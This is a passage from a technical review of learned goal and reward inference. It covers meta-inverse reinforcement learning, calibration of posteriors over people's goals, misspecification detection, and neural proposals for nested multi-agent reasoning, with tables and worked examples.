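The network also did well with systematic errors, as long as different goals led to different behaviour. If the gripper always goes to the mirror image of the goal, its path identifies the goal as precisely as a direct approach would. Random errors did more harm because they remove information about the goal.

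The next table shows how the score on the hard demonstrations depended on the amount of training data. The network saw ten demonstrations of each new task.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reach | Pick-place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 1,280 | 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 320 | 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 320 | 100 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
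| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

On reach, 1,280 tasks with 100 labels each gave a better score than 80 tasks with 10,000 labels each, although the second data set has six times as many labels. A new task gives the network an example of how behaviour relates to a different goal, while more labels for an old task only add detail about the same reward function. The pick-place scores have standard errors of 0.05 to 0.09 in most rows, so the small reversals in that column are probably noise.

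Most of the failures came from gaps in the labelled states. Where the network had no labels, it sometimes predicted high rewards for no good reason, and the reinforcement learning algorithm exploited those errors. In pick-place, the network fitted the large reward for success at the expense of the small rewards for grasping, so some policies never picked the object up. The researchers reduced this problem by increasing the share of pick-place states during training. They note that the usual remedy, keeping the policy close to the demonstrations, isn't available when the demonstrations are bad.

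They also trained a variant that outputs the three coordinates of the goal instead of a reward function. With 80 tasks, it scored 0.93 on reach and 0.76 on pick-place, compared with at most 0.81 and 0.50 for the reward network. It needed only 80 labels, one per task, while the reward network had up to 800,000. The comparison favours the goal network, because Meta-World's built-in controllers moved the arm for it and could not exploit errors as a trained policy can. But it also shows how simple these reward functions are, since they differed between tasks only in the goal position. The experiments tested the network on very indirect behaviour, but did not test whether it could infer how much a person values different things relative to each other.

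The mirrored demonstrations also show how much the result depends on the proof's last assumption. Suppose a network is trained only on arms that go to the mirror image of their goal, and is then shown an arm that goes directly to its goal. The new arm's path looks exactly like paths from training, so the network cannot detect the change and will put the reward on the wrong side of the table. With more training data of the old kind, it would place the reward more precisely at the wrong location.

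### Inverting a learned planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use labelled rewards in the opposite direction. They train a network to predict a target's policy from its reward function and the map, so the network can model the target's systematic errors. It is a *value iteration network*, whose layers imitate the steps of value iteration. To infer the reward behind new behaviour, the researchers fix the network's weights, guess the reward of every square, and adjust the guesses by gradient descent until the predicted policy matches the observed one. A second version, which needs no labels, first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the target. This version assumes that the target is nearly optimal.

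Their benchmark consists of random mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which have a positive or negative reward. There are six kinds of target. One is optimal, and two overvalue immediate rewards, of which one gives in to temptation and the other plans a route around it. A fourth looks only a few steps ahead. The last two are over- or underconfident about the chance that a move will succeed. Each kind also exists in a version with Boltzmann noise. The score is the reward earned by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. These are averages over the six kinds of target:

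| Behaviour model | Without noise | With Boltzmann noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal agents | 87 | 47 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann agents | 75 | 85 |
| Network trained on the target's labelled tasks | 87 | 92 |
| Network adjusted to the target without labels | 87 | 86 |
| Exact planner that assumes an optimal target | 96 | 48 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain from learning a target's biases is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network. Their results support this for targets without noise, where the exact planner scored highest even though most of these targets were biased. With noisy targets, however, the learned model scored nearly twice as high as the exact planner, whose assumption about the target was then badly wrong.

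The researchers also moved the walls, left the rewards in place, and checked how well each method predicted the target's actions. For the optimal target, the best predictions came from a network that had learned the planner and the rewards together without first imitating optimal agents. It predicted 72 per cent of the actions correctly, but planning with its rewards earned only 3 per cent of the maximum. The exact planner predicted only 26 per cent of the actions, but planning with its rewards earned 98 per cent. Predictive accuracy was therefore a poor guide to which method had inferred useful rewards, although the accuracy figures are hard to interpret because several actions are often equally good in these mazes. A method can predict behaviour well with the wrong rewards because many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. For example, an agent that maximises a reward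 acts like one that minimises its negative.

Schwarzer and colleagues reran this benchmark with a version of their own network that takes the target's policy and directly outputs the reward of every square. It came close to the maximum for all 12 targets and did at least as well as the learned planner on each. They suspect that it benefits from skipping the planner, which the other method must learn and then invert. The network was given the probability of every action in every square, whereas an observer of a few trajectories would know how the target acts only in the squares it visited. The network also outputs only the reward, so it can't be used to check whether that reward would have produced the observed behaviour, as a forward model can.

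### Learning a prior from unlabelled tasks

*Meta-inverse reinforcement learning* needs no reward labels. It uses demonstrations of many related tasks to learn which reward functions are plausible, so that a few demonstrations of a new task are enough to find its reward. It assumes a model of how the target's rewards affect its behaviour. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2018) uses the maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues. Under this model, if one route is worth one unit more than another and both are equally possible, the target is 2.7 times as likely to take the better one.

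Xu and colleagues look for good starting weights, θ, for a reward network. For each training task, they take a step from θ that makes a few demonstrations more probable, and then measure how probable other demonstrations of the same task have become:

φ = θ − α × gradient of loss(θ) on the first demonstrations

choose θ to minimise the sum over tasks of loss(φ) on the other demonstrations

The loss is the negative logarithm of the demonstrations' probability. Each step raises the reward of places that the target visited more often than the current reward function predicts, and lowers the reward of places it visited less often. The starting weights act as a prior because the final reward function can only be a few steps away from them. This method saves data but, unlike a theory-of-mind network, saves little computation, because every step requires solving a planning problem. It also requires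 knowing how actions change the world.

In one experiment, an agent moved through simulated homes, either to reach a place or to carry an object from one place to another. After five demonstrations of a new carrying task in a familiar house, the agent succeeded in 52 per cent of cases with a reward inferred by the meta-learned network, compared with 42 per cent with a reward network trained from scratch. In new houses, the figures were 56 and 48 per cent. On tasks that involved only walking, the gain was three percentage points or less, and training from scratch already reached about 90 per cent. Ordinary pretraining on all tasks together did worse than training from scratch, so the benefit came from training the network specifically to adapt.

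*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) replaces these steps with a single pass through a network, which makes the method much more like ToMnet. An inference network q(m | τ) takes one demonstration τ and outputs a distribution over a *context variable* m, which stands for the task. A reward network then calculates f(s, a, m) for any state s and action a. The training demonstrations come from several tasks and are not labeled by task.

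Yu and colleagues train the reward network alongside a policy that learns to earn its rewards and a classifier that learns to distinguish the policy's trajectories from the demonstrations. The classifier's formula contains the reward, so improving the classifier also improves the reward network. The reward network could still ignore m and treat all tasks alike, so they add a term to the training objective that is high only if q can recover m from the trajectories of a policy trained for m. They tested the method on simulated mazes and robots.

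These methods learn which rewards are common but not how targets behave. Yu and colleagues use the same maximum entropy model as Xu and colleagues, and *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise assumes that every task's demonstrations come from an expert. Under the maximum entropy model, as under the Boltzmann model, a systematic mistake looks like a preference. If every arm in the training data went to the mirror image of its goal, these methods would place the reward at the mirror image, and adding more tasks would strengthen the error unless someone supplied labels to correct it.

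### Goals an agent sets itself

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) describes an agent trained without labels or demonstrations. The agent generates its own data in a simulator by repeatedly choosing a goal from the states it has visited least and trying to reach it. A network learns to score how likely an action is to lead to a given state by distinguishing states that followed the action from states in other episodes. The agent's policy favours actions with a high score for the current goal but keeps some randomness.

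The agent knows which goal it was pursuing in each episode, so every recording comes with a free label. An inference network learns to recover the goal from the trajectory, with the loss

goal loss = −log q(goal | trajectory)

The network infers a goal from one demonstration by another agent, and the policy can pursue that goal immediately without further training. Rabinowitz and colleagues had suggested that an observer might learn to infer other agents' beliefs from its own. Here the observer learns to infer goals from its own, so it is the only agent in its training population.

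The network also has to consider how easy each goal is to reach. Under the maximum entropy model, the posterior is

P(g | trajectory) ∝ P(g) × exp(total reward under g) / Z(g)

where Z(g) is large if many trajectories earn a high reward for goal g. Suppose a demonstration earns 3 units under goal A and 2 under goal B, with equal priors. Without Z, goal A would have a probability of 0.73. But A may be a doorway that most routes pass through, with log Z = 2.5, while B is a remote corner with log Z = 0.5. The exponents are then 0.5 and 1.5, and B has a probability of 0.73. The inference network doesn't need to calculate Z, because its training data contain many episodes that pass through the doorway on the way to somewhere else.

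Wantlin and colleagues prove that their training objective leads to the correct goal under this model. They also prove that a rival method, which infers rewards without the correction, can confuse two targets even if it has learned the best policy for every reward. In tests with simulated robots, their agent imitated demonstrations better than the alternatives. However, the demonstrators had learned to reach goals using the same family of algorithms as the agent, so they probably behaved much as the agent would. A person who moves differently or makes systematic mistakes would not match the agent in this way, and the researchers say more work is needed before the method is used with people or where safety matters.

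The researchers extended the method to running, jumping and flipping by letting the goal include the robot's speed as well as its position, and it again did better than the alternatives. But a single goal state still specifies less than a reward function, because it leaves out second choices, such as Korean food for the student.

### Two equally likely goals

Suppose an assistant can fetch one of two objects, A or B. The person's behaviour so far is equally consistent with wanting either. Fetching the object they want earns a reward of 10, and fetching the other earns nothing. A network trained with squared loss on rewards will predict 5 for each object. Fetching either has an expected value of 5, which is the best the assistant can do if it has to act now.

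The same loss works badly on goal coordinates. If the objects are at opposite ends of a table, the mean of their coordinates is in the middle, where there is nothing to fetch. Wantlin and colleagues' network outputs a bell curve over goals, which has only one peak and so can't represent two separate goals either. A reward network can give both ends of the table a value of 5 and the middle a value of 0.

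But the assistant may also be able to ask. If a question costs 1 unit and the answer is reliable, asking and then fetching the right object is worth 10 − 1 = 9, which is much better than 5. The predicted rewards don't reveal this, because they would be the same for a person who values both objects at exactly 5. Asking that person would waste 1 unit. In general,

gain from asking = E[best return for the true reward] − best return for the mean reward − cost of asking

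A network that outputs the posterior mean gives the assistant what it needs for the second term, but not for the first. The same applies to waiting, if the person's next few steps would settle the question.

Adding a variance for each prediction would help only partly. In the last three rows of this table, both objects have a mean reward of 5 and a variance of 25:

| What the person may want | Fetch one now | Ask first |
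|---|---|---|
| Both objects are worth exactly 5 | 5 | 4 |
| One is worth 10 and the other 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Each is worth 10 or 0, independently | 5 | 6.5 |
| Both are worth 10, or both are worth 0 | 5 | 4 |

In the last row, the assistant is very uncertain about the rewards, but asking would not change what it should fetch. Whether to ask depends on how the rewards of different objects vary together, so the assistant needs probabilities for whole reward functions.

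## How far the network's posterior can be trusted

An assistant relies on the network's probabilities to decide whether to ask a question. At the fork in the earlier example, the exact posterior after one step left was 0.8 for goal A and 0.2 for goal B. Suppose a trained network outputs 0.95 and 0.05. As before, fetching the right object is worth 10, fetching the wrong one is worth nothing, and asking a question subtracts 1. Under the exact posterior, fetching A is worth 8 and asking first is worth 9, so the assistant should ask. Under the network's posterior, fetching A appears to be worth 9.5, which is more than 9, so the assistant doesn't ask and brings the wrong object one time in five.

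### Sources of error

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's output q from the exact posterior p is

KL(q ‖ p) = 0.95 × log(0.95 / 0.8) + 0.05 × log(0.05 / 0.2) = 0.094

The divergence is in nats because the logarithms are natural. In the other direction, KL(p ‖ q) is 0.14 nats, which is how much the network's average log loss at this fork exceeds the lowest possible loss.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the divergence into two parts. Let q* be the distribution closest to p among all those that the network's output format can express. Then

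KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q* ‖ p) + [KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p)]

The term KL(q* ‖ p) is the *approximation gap*, which arises when the family of distributions is too simple, as with the single bell curve for two separate goals. The term in square brackets is the *amortization gap*, which arises because the network uses the same weights for every target, so its output for a particular target can be worse than the best distribution in the family. In the fork example, the network outputs a separate probability for each goal and could have output exactly 0.8 and 0.2, so the approximation gap is zero and the amortization gap is the full 0.094 nats.

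Training on too few agents also adds to the amortization gap, as does using a network too small to compute the right output for every target. The formula doesn't distinguish these causes, but a researcher can enlarge the network or the training set and see whether the gap shrinks.

Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in variational autoencoders, which compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them. To find q*, they optimised the distribution separately for each image. These are the average gaps in nats for networks that output bell curves:

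| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The amortization gap was larger than the approximation gap for the harder images. A larger inference network reduced it from 4.22 to 3.09 for images of clothing, but larger networks also overfitted, so their inferences were less accurate for new images. The approximation gap may be larger for observers of agents than for these autoencoders. An autoencoder learns its model of the images along with the inference, and Cremer and colleagues found that the model adapts so that its posteriors fit the chosen family of distributions. A simulator of agents can't adapt because it is fixed in advance.

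Neither gap includes errors in the simulator, because p is the exact posterior under the simulator's own assumptions. If the simulated agents have a β of 1.39 and the real target has a β of 0.5, a network that outputs 0.8 has no error by this formula. But the correct probability after the step left is only 0.62. Further training on the same simulator would not correct this.

### Reliability diagrams

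A network is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that goals to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are the true ones 80 per cent of the time. To check this, a researcher collects many cases with a known goal and sorts them into bins by the probability of the network's top choice. A *reliability diagram* plots the accuracy in each bin against the average stated probability. A calibrated network follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number:

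ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The network at the fork has a confidence of 0.95 and is right 80 per cent of the time, so its ECE is 0.15.

Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026), in *When to Act*, measured the ECE of a network that predicts people's next action in a kitchen, such as cutting or pouring. They want to use such predictions in a device that supports the movements of people with tremor. The network receives two seconds of gaze, hand and scene data, ending half a second before the action. For people it had not been trained on, it chose the right verb out of 21 in 40 per cent of cases, with an ECE of 0.40. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 80 per cent. Part of this error may come from the training loss, which gave rare verbs extra weight, so predicting the true frequencies did not minimise it.

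The researchers then corrected the probabilities using data from other people. *Temperature scaling* divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. At the fork, a constant of 2.12 would turn 0.95 into 0.8. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.071. *Isotonic regression*, which fits a rising curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy, reduced it to 0.039. Neither method changed accuracy much.

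The device acts only if its corrected confidence is above a threshold. If the calibration error in every bin above a threshold of 0.9 is at most 0.04, at least 86 per cent of its actions will be based on a correct prediction. An ECE of 0.039 doesn't guarantee this, because it is an average over all cases and the error could be larger in the few where the device acts. Correcting the confidence also requires the right answers, which a video can supply for actions but not for rewards.

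### Simulation-based calibration

In a simulator the true rewards are known. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a test that uses this knowledge and works for continuous quantities such as rewards. Applied to an observer, it has these steps:

1. Draw a reward function from the simulator's prior.
2. Simulate a target with this reward function and record its behaviour.
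3. Give the recording to the network and draw, say, nine reward functions from its posterior.
4. Choose a quantity, such as the reward for Korean food, and count how many of the nine draws have a lower value than the true one. This count is the *rank*, which can be anything from 0 to 9.
5. Repeat this for many targets and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the posterior is exact, the true value behaves like one more draw from it, so each of its ten possible ranks among the nine draws should occur in about 10 per cent of cases. If the posterior is too narrow, the true value falls below or above all nine draws too often, which makes ranks 0 and 9 too common and gives the histogram a U shape. A posterior that is too wide produces a hump in the middle, and one biased in one direction produces a slope.

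*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) emphasises that the result depends on the quantity chosen in step 4. Suppose one of two objects is worth 10 to the person and the other is worth nothing, but the network's posterior treats them as either both worth 10 or both worth nothing. The probabilities for each object on its own are correct, so a test on either reward finds no error, but a test on the difference between the two rewards would. An assistant that used this posterior would have no reason to ask which object the person wants.

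Passing the test is also weak evidence that the posterior is right for any particular target. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that even exact Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior. For example, the ideal forecast of 0.61 for the mixed population of habitual and erratic agents is right on average but wrong for either species. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, propose a version of the test that checks the inference for the observed data instead of averaging over the whole prior. This would suit an assistant that serves one person, but it still relies on the simulator's model of how behaviour arises.

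### Calibrated but useless

A network that ignores the target and always outputs the prior is perfectly calibrated. In the fork example, it would give each goal a probability of 0.5, and each goal would be correct half the time. An evaluation therefore needs to measure how much the network has learned from the behaviour, in addition to calibration.

One such measure is *posterior contraction*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the posterior variance to the prior variance. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) uses it alongside calibration error. Another measure is the *expected information gain*, the average of log(posterior / prior) for the true goal. The table gives both measures for four networks, which assign different probabilities to the goal the step suggests.

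| Probability of the suggested goal | ECE | Contraction | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the prior) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 (exact) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

Ranking networks by contraction alone would favour the most overconfident one. Information gain is highest for the exact posterior and falls below zero at a confidence of 0.99, so by this measure an observer that is nearly certain but wrong one time in five is worse than no observer.

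### Measurements for goals and rewards

Where the exact posterior can be computed, the most direct check is to compare the network's output with it, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did for their random agents. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for a method that infers people's costs and expectations from simple perception and movement tasks. The network learns which action is best for given costs and expectations, and a standard sampling algorithm then infers each person's costs and expectations. In cases where an exact formula for the best action exists, the method's posteriors on simulated data closely matched those computed with the formula.

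This design has no amortization gap in the inference itself, because the sampling starts afresh for each person. It can draw 20,000 samples from 60 trials in ten seconds. Errors in the predicted actions could still distort the result. The researchers also found that different combinations of expectations and costs can produce such similar behaviour that they are hard to tell apart, and a good posterior should remain wide in such cases.

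*WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) tested the calibration of goal predictions on simulated robots, pedestrians at intersections and vehicles at roundabouts. Paths to different exits often start the same, so an observer that settles on one exit too soon can be overconfident even if its guess turns out to be right. WoRD learns how agents move towards a given goal, generates paths to each candidate goal that fit the movement so far, and combines the results with Bayes' rule. Anschel and Keren report that it treated several goals as possible while the path was ambiguous, whereas classifiers and filters became overconfident or settled on one.

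The classifiers' overconfidence more likely comes from a large network's ability to memorise the labels of a limited set of paths than from the log loss. The log loss has been blamed for pushing all the probability onto the labelled goal, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the expected log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies.

Most studies of goal inference report accuracy, which at least indicates how confident a network should be on average. For new walkers on the simulated campus, Doering and colleagues' structured network ranked the true destination first in 12 per cent of cases after a tenth of the path and in 60 per cent after nine tenths. If the network were calibrated, its average confidence in its top choice would also rise from about 12 to 60 per cent.

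Two other papers measured calibration for related quantities. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) infers from 150 demonstrations which trajectories a simulated robot is allowed to take. Its method was better calibrated than an earlier one on 500 test trajectories, half of them allowed. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025) applies simulation-based calibration to a network that estimates how agents move. The network was well calibrated for three parameters but overconfident about a fourth, and its calibration improved when the number of training simulations rose from 3,000 to 30,000.

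There is little evidence that an inferred reward function can be trusted. No one seems to have published a measurement of calibration for whole reward functions inferred by a meta-learned observer. Schwarzer and colleagues' reward network outputs only the mean reward, so it provides no uncertainty estimate to check.

### Overconfidence with a correct simulator

Amortized inference is more common in the natural sciences, where researchers have tested it more thoroughly. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods on seven problems, including particle collisions, epidemics and queues. It measured *coverage*, which is how often a region that should contain the true parameters with a given probability, such as 95 per cent, does contain them. The test data came from the same simulators as the training data, so any shortfall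 in coverage was due to the inference.

Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be greater with few simulations, but even the largest training sets, with about 131,000 simulations, did not guarantee good coverage. Amortized methods were generally less overconfident than methods that compute each posterior separately. They are also much easier to check, because a trained network can process thousands of test cases without retraining. Checking an amortized method took about 200 days of processor time, compared with 2,800 for a non-amortized one.

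Newer results are mixed. In *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), a network trained on 5,000 simulations of a damped oscillator was only mildly overconfident in 200 test cases. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) reports good calibration on most tasks after 30,000 simulations each, but clear overconfidence on one whose data included 92 irrelevant numbers. That model also had to learn to generate the irrelevant numbers, which may have made the task harder than for a network that only infers parameters. But irrelevant data could still be a problem for theory-of-mind networks, since a camera in a kitchen also records many details unrelated to what the cook wants.

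Hermans and colleagues argue that it is better for posteriors to be too wide than too narrow, because a scientist who wrongly rules out a value may never return to it. The same preference makes sense for an assistant when a needless question reduces its reward by 1 and fetching the wrong object reduces it by 10. If questions reduced the reward nearly as much as mistakes, underconfidence would be just as bad as overconfidence.

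### Targets unlike the simulated ones

Exact Bayesian inference can also be confidently wrong when the simulator is wrong. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that this generally happens when the data are informative and the model is misspecified. One example is an observer that assumes too high a β at the fork.

A network can make this worse by departing from Bayes' rule. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a model of human decisions in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold and triggers a response. They trained a network to infer the model's five parameters from reaction times. They then replaced 10 per cent of the simulated reaction times with fast guesses, to mimic inattention, or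 with very slow responses, to mimic mind wandering.

The researchers compared the network's posterior with one from a slow but reliable sampling method that used the same, now incorrect, model. The table gives the median distance between the two posteriors and shows how far the network's internal summaries of the data were from those of ordinary simulated data.

| Data | Distance between posteriors | Distance between summaries |
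|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 10% fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 10% slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| 10% fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |

These distances don't include the model's own error, since both methods used the same model. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper on a software library for amortized inference, warns that under such conditions the network's output may no longer correspond to any coherent Bayesian update. A user then can't interpret its probabilities as those the assumed model implies.

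The distance between summaries can show when real data differ from the simulated data used in training. Schmitt and colleagues add a term to the training loss that makes the summaries of simulated data follow a standard normal distribution. They then compare the summaries of real data with the simulated ones and flag the real data if the distance exceeds a threshold set to give 5 per cent false alarms. A theory-of-mind network could apply the same test to its character embeddings.

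Misspecification is harder to detect with little data. Schmitt and colleagues deliberately left out one of three components of an epidemic model. From a single time series, their test detected the omission in 99.8, 79 or 63 per cent of cases, depending on the component. With five series, it detected nearly all omissions. When they applied the test to COVID-19 data from Germany for March and April 2020, it detected no misspecification, and they concluded that their model was well specified for that period. That conclusion is too strong, because a test on one series would miss the least detectable of the three omissions more than a third of the time. An assistant that has seen only a few episodes of one person's behaviour could likewise fail to detect that its model is misspecified.

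The choice of summaries also matters. In a simple experiment on estimating averages, a network with two summary numbers failed to detect changes in the noise, but its estimates were hardly affected. A network with four detected the changes but gave worse estimates.

Some errors cannot be detected from behaviour. If a network has trained on robot arms that go to the mirror image of their goal, an arm that goes straight to its goal will not trigger the alarm, because the distance between the summaries is zero.

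### Repairs

*Per-case refinement* reduces the amortization gap. An optimisation algorithm starts from the network's output and improves it for the current target, as *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes. At the fork, the algorithm would compute the probability of the step under each goal and move the output from 0.95 towards 0.8. *ASPIRE* (2024) reports that a refined network was almost as well calibrated as a method that computes each posterior separately, with a small fraction of the computation, although the comparison used a single test case. Weighting samples from the network by an explicit model can also correct its output.

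Refinement takes extra time for each target and usually needs an explicit behaviour model, which the network was partly meant to replace. It only brings the output closer to the exact posterior under that model, so if the model has the wrong β, the refined answer will be wrong too.

*Ensembles* average the posteriors of several networks trained separately on the same simulations. Suppose five networks give goal A probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65. The average is 0.8, and the spread suggests that the training data did not settle the answer. Hermans and colleagues found that ensembles of five had consistently higher coverage than the average for single networks, but some were still overconfident. Training each network on a different random resample of the data did not always help, possibly because each was trained on fewer distinct simulations. Agreement within an ensemble is not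 evidence that the simulator is right, because networks trained on the same wrong simulator can all favor the same wrong goal.

One remedy for errors in the simulator is to include some disturbed behaviour in training. BayesFlow 2 describes training on simulated outliers, which makes a network much more robust but somewhat less accurate on ordinary data. This helps with the kinds of disturbance included in the simulations.

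Another remedy is to learn the target's habits from recordings. *GRAIL* (2026) tests this on agents that consistently prefer one of several equally short routes. It learned the agents' movements from ten recorded paths per goal and then identified the goal perfectly after seeing 20 to 40 per cent of a new path. A method based on learning reward-optimal behaviour did worse because the agents' preference among routes made no difference to the reward. GRAIL needs recordings labelled with the goal, which can be collected for a few known destinations but are much harder to get for everything a person might value.

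A robot can also plan for several possible intentions at once. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024), the robot selects these intentions using a network's confidence scores and asks for help when it is too uncertain. The method offers a statistical guarantee on how often the robot completes its task. Such guarantees hold on average for situations like those used to set the confidence thresholds, so they would not cover a person who behaves differently from everyone in that data.

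Schmitt and colleagues suggest using the network for ordinary cases and a slower, separate calculation for cases flagged by an alarm. For an assistant, this would remove the part of the error that comes from the network, but the slower calculation would still need a better behaviour model than the one that triggered the alarm.

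## Neural proposals inside explicit inverse planning

In a hybrid system, a network proposes a few likely goals from the target's behaviour, and a planner then computes how probable that behaviour would be under each one. The planner therefore does not need to consider every possible goal. Its calculations also correct the network's probabilities for every target, including those that would not trigger an alarm.

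### Importance weights

The correction uses *importance sampling*, a standard statistical method. The network's output, q, serves as a *proposal distribution*. The system draws goals from it at random and gives each draw a weight:

weight(goal) = P(goal) × P(actions | goal) / q(goal)

The numerator is the prior times the likelihood, as in Bayes' rule, and the planner supplies the likelihood. Dividing by q corrects for the network's bias, because each sample of a goal that the network proposes too often gets a smaller weight.

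At the fork, both goals have a prior of 0.5, and the step left has a probability of 0.8 under goal A and 0.2 under goal B. Suppose a poor network proposes A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7. Each draw of A then has a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.3 = 1.33, and each draw of B has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.14. Of 1,000 draws, about 300 are A and 700 are B, so the weights add up to about 400 for A and 100 for B. Dividing each total by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2, the exact posterior, even though the network proposed the less likely goal more often.

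With few draws, the quality of the proposals matters more, because a goal that the network never proposes gets no weight. Ten draws from this poor network will miss A about 3 per cent of the time. The overconfident network from the earlier example, which gives A a probability of 0.95, will miss B in 60 per cent of such samples, and the system will then give A a probability of 1. A network that moderately favours the wrong goal can therefore be a safer source of proposals than one that favours the right goal too strongly.

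With two goals, the planner could score both, but sampling becomes worthwhile when there are hundreds. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which a player stacks lettered blocks to spell an English word and an observer guesses the word. The blocks in each scenario could spell between 145 and 807 words. A simple statistical model of letter sequences, used in place of a neural network, proposes words by completing the letters stacked so far. If the tower reads "ink", for example, it may propose "pink". If the player then puts a T on top of the P block, "pink" is still a natural way to complete "ink", but the planner gives it a low probability because a player who wanted "pink" would not have covered the P.

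The planner partly made up for weak proposals. On its own, the crudest method, which completed a tower chosen at random, gave the true word an average probability of 0.07. With planner weights and five hypotheses at a time, the probability rose to 0.16, almost as high as with the best proposals (0.17). With two hypotheses, the crudest method reached 0.12 and the best method 0.16.

Some scenarios began with moves that suggested the wrong word, and in one of them both the two-hypothesis version and the human participants kept the misleading guesses "atom" and "custom". Larger samples tended to avoid this, because the algorithm proposes new words after every step and a larger sample gives it more chances to find the right one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted to model human guessing, which the two-hypothesis version resembled most closely, but an assistant would do better with the larger sample.

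### Alice, Bob and an observer

The number of hypotheses grows even faster when agents reason about each other. Suppose Alice wants an apple, and Bob may want to help or hinder her, but neither knows the other's goal. If Bob brings her a pear, he may be hindering her, or he may be trying to help but mistaken about what she wants. To tell which, Alice has to infer how Bob infers her goal, which is called *nested reasoning*.

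The *interactive POMDP* (I-POMDP), which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, describes it in levels. It extends the POMDP by including the other agent's mind in what an agent is uncertain about:

- A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the state of the world.
- A level-1 agent has beliefs about the state, the other agent's goal and the other agent's level-0 beliefs.
- A level-2 agent has beliefs about the state, the other agent's goal and the other agent's level-1 beliefs, and so on.

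Inference at each level requires inference at the level below. Planning also requires it, since an agent has to predict how its actions will change what the other agent believes. If an agent considers ten hypotheses at each level, two levels produce 100 combinations and three produce 1,000.

Researchers had used importance sampling on such problems without learned proposals. *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018) simulated a chaser looking for a runner on a map of Bremen. Before each move, the chaser imagines possible routes for itself and, for each one, several routes for a runner trying to avoid it. With 50 chaser routes and 20 runner routes for each, every move would require simulating 1,000 runner routes. The program picks each runner's start and destination at random from a list, so much of its computation goes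 to implausible cases.

Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, replaced random proposals with trained ones. They call the proposing networks *recognition networks* and train them from the bottom level up:

1. Simulate level-0 agents, and train a network to infer the state of the world from what an agent has seen and done.
2. Simulate the behaviour that a level-1 agent has to interpret, using the first network to speed up the agents' inferences, and train a second network to infer the other agent's goal.
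3. Repeat for each higher level, using the networks from the levels below.

The training loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the exact posterior from the network's output. As with ToMnet, minimising it requires only simulated cases with known answers. All levels share the network that proposes states, but each has its own network for goals. The system computes the other agent's beliefs without a proposal network, using a small weighted set of hypotheses at the level below. It updates this set as the other agent makes new observations.

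With equal priors over goals, the weight of each hypothesis is

weight = P(states) × P(other agent's actions | its beliefs and goal) / [q(states) × q(goal)]

If the other agent's actions are hidden, the numerator is a sum over the actions it could have taken. The planner for the level below supplies the probability of each action.

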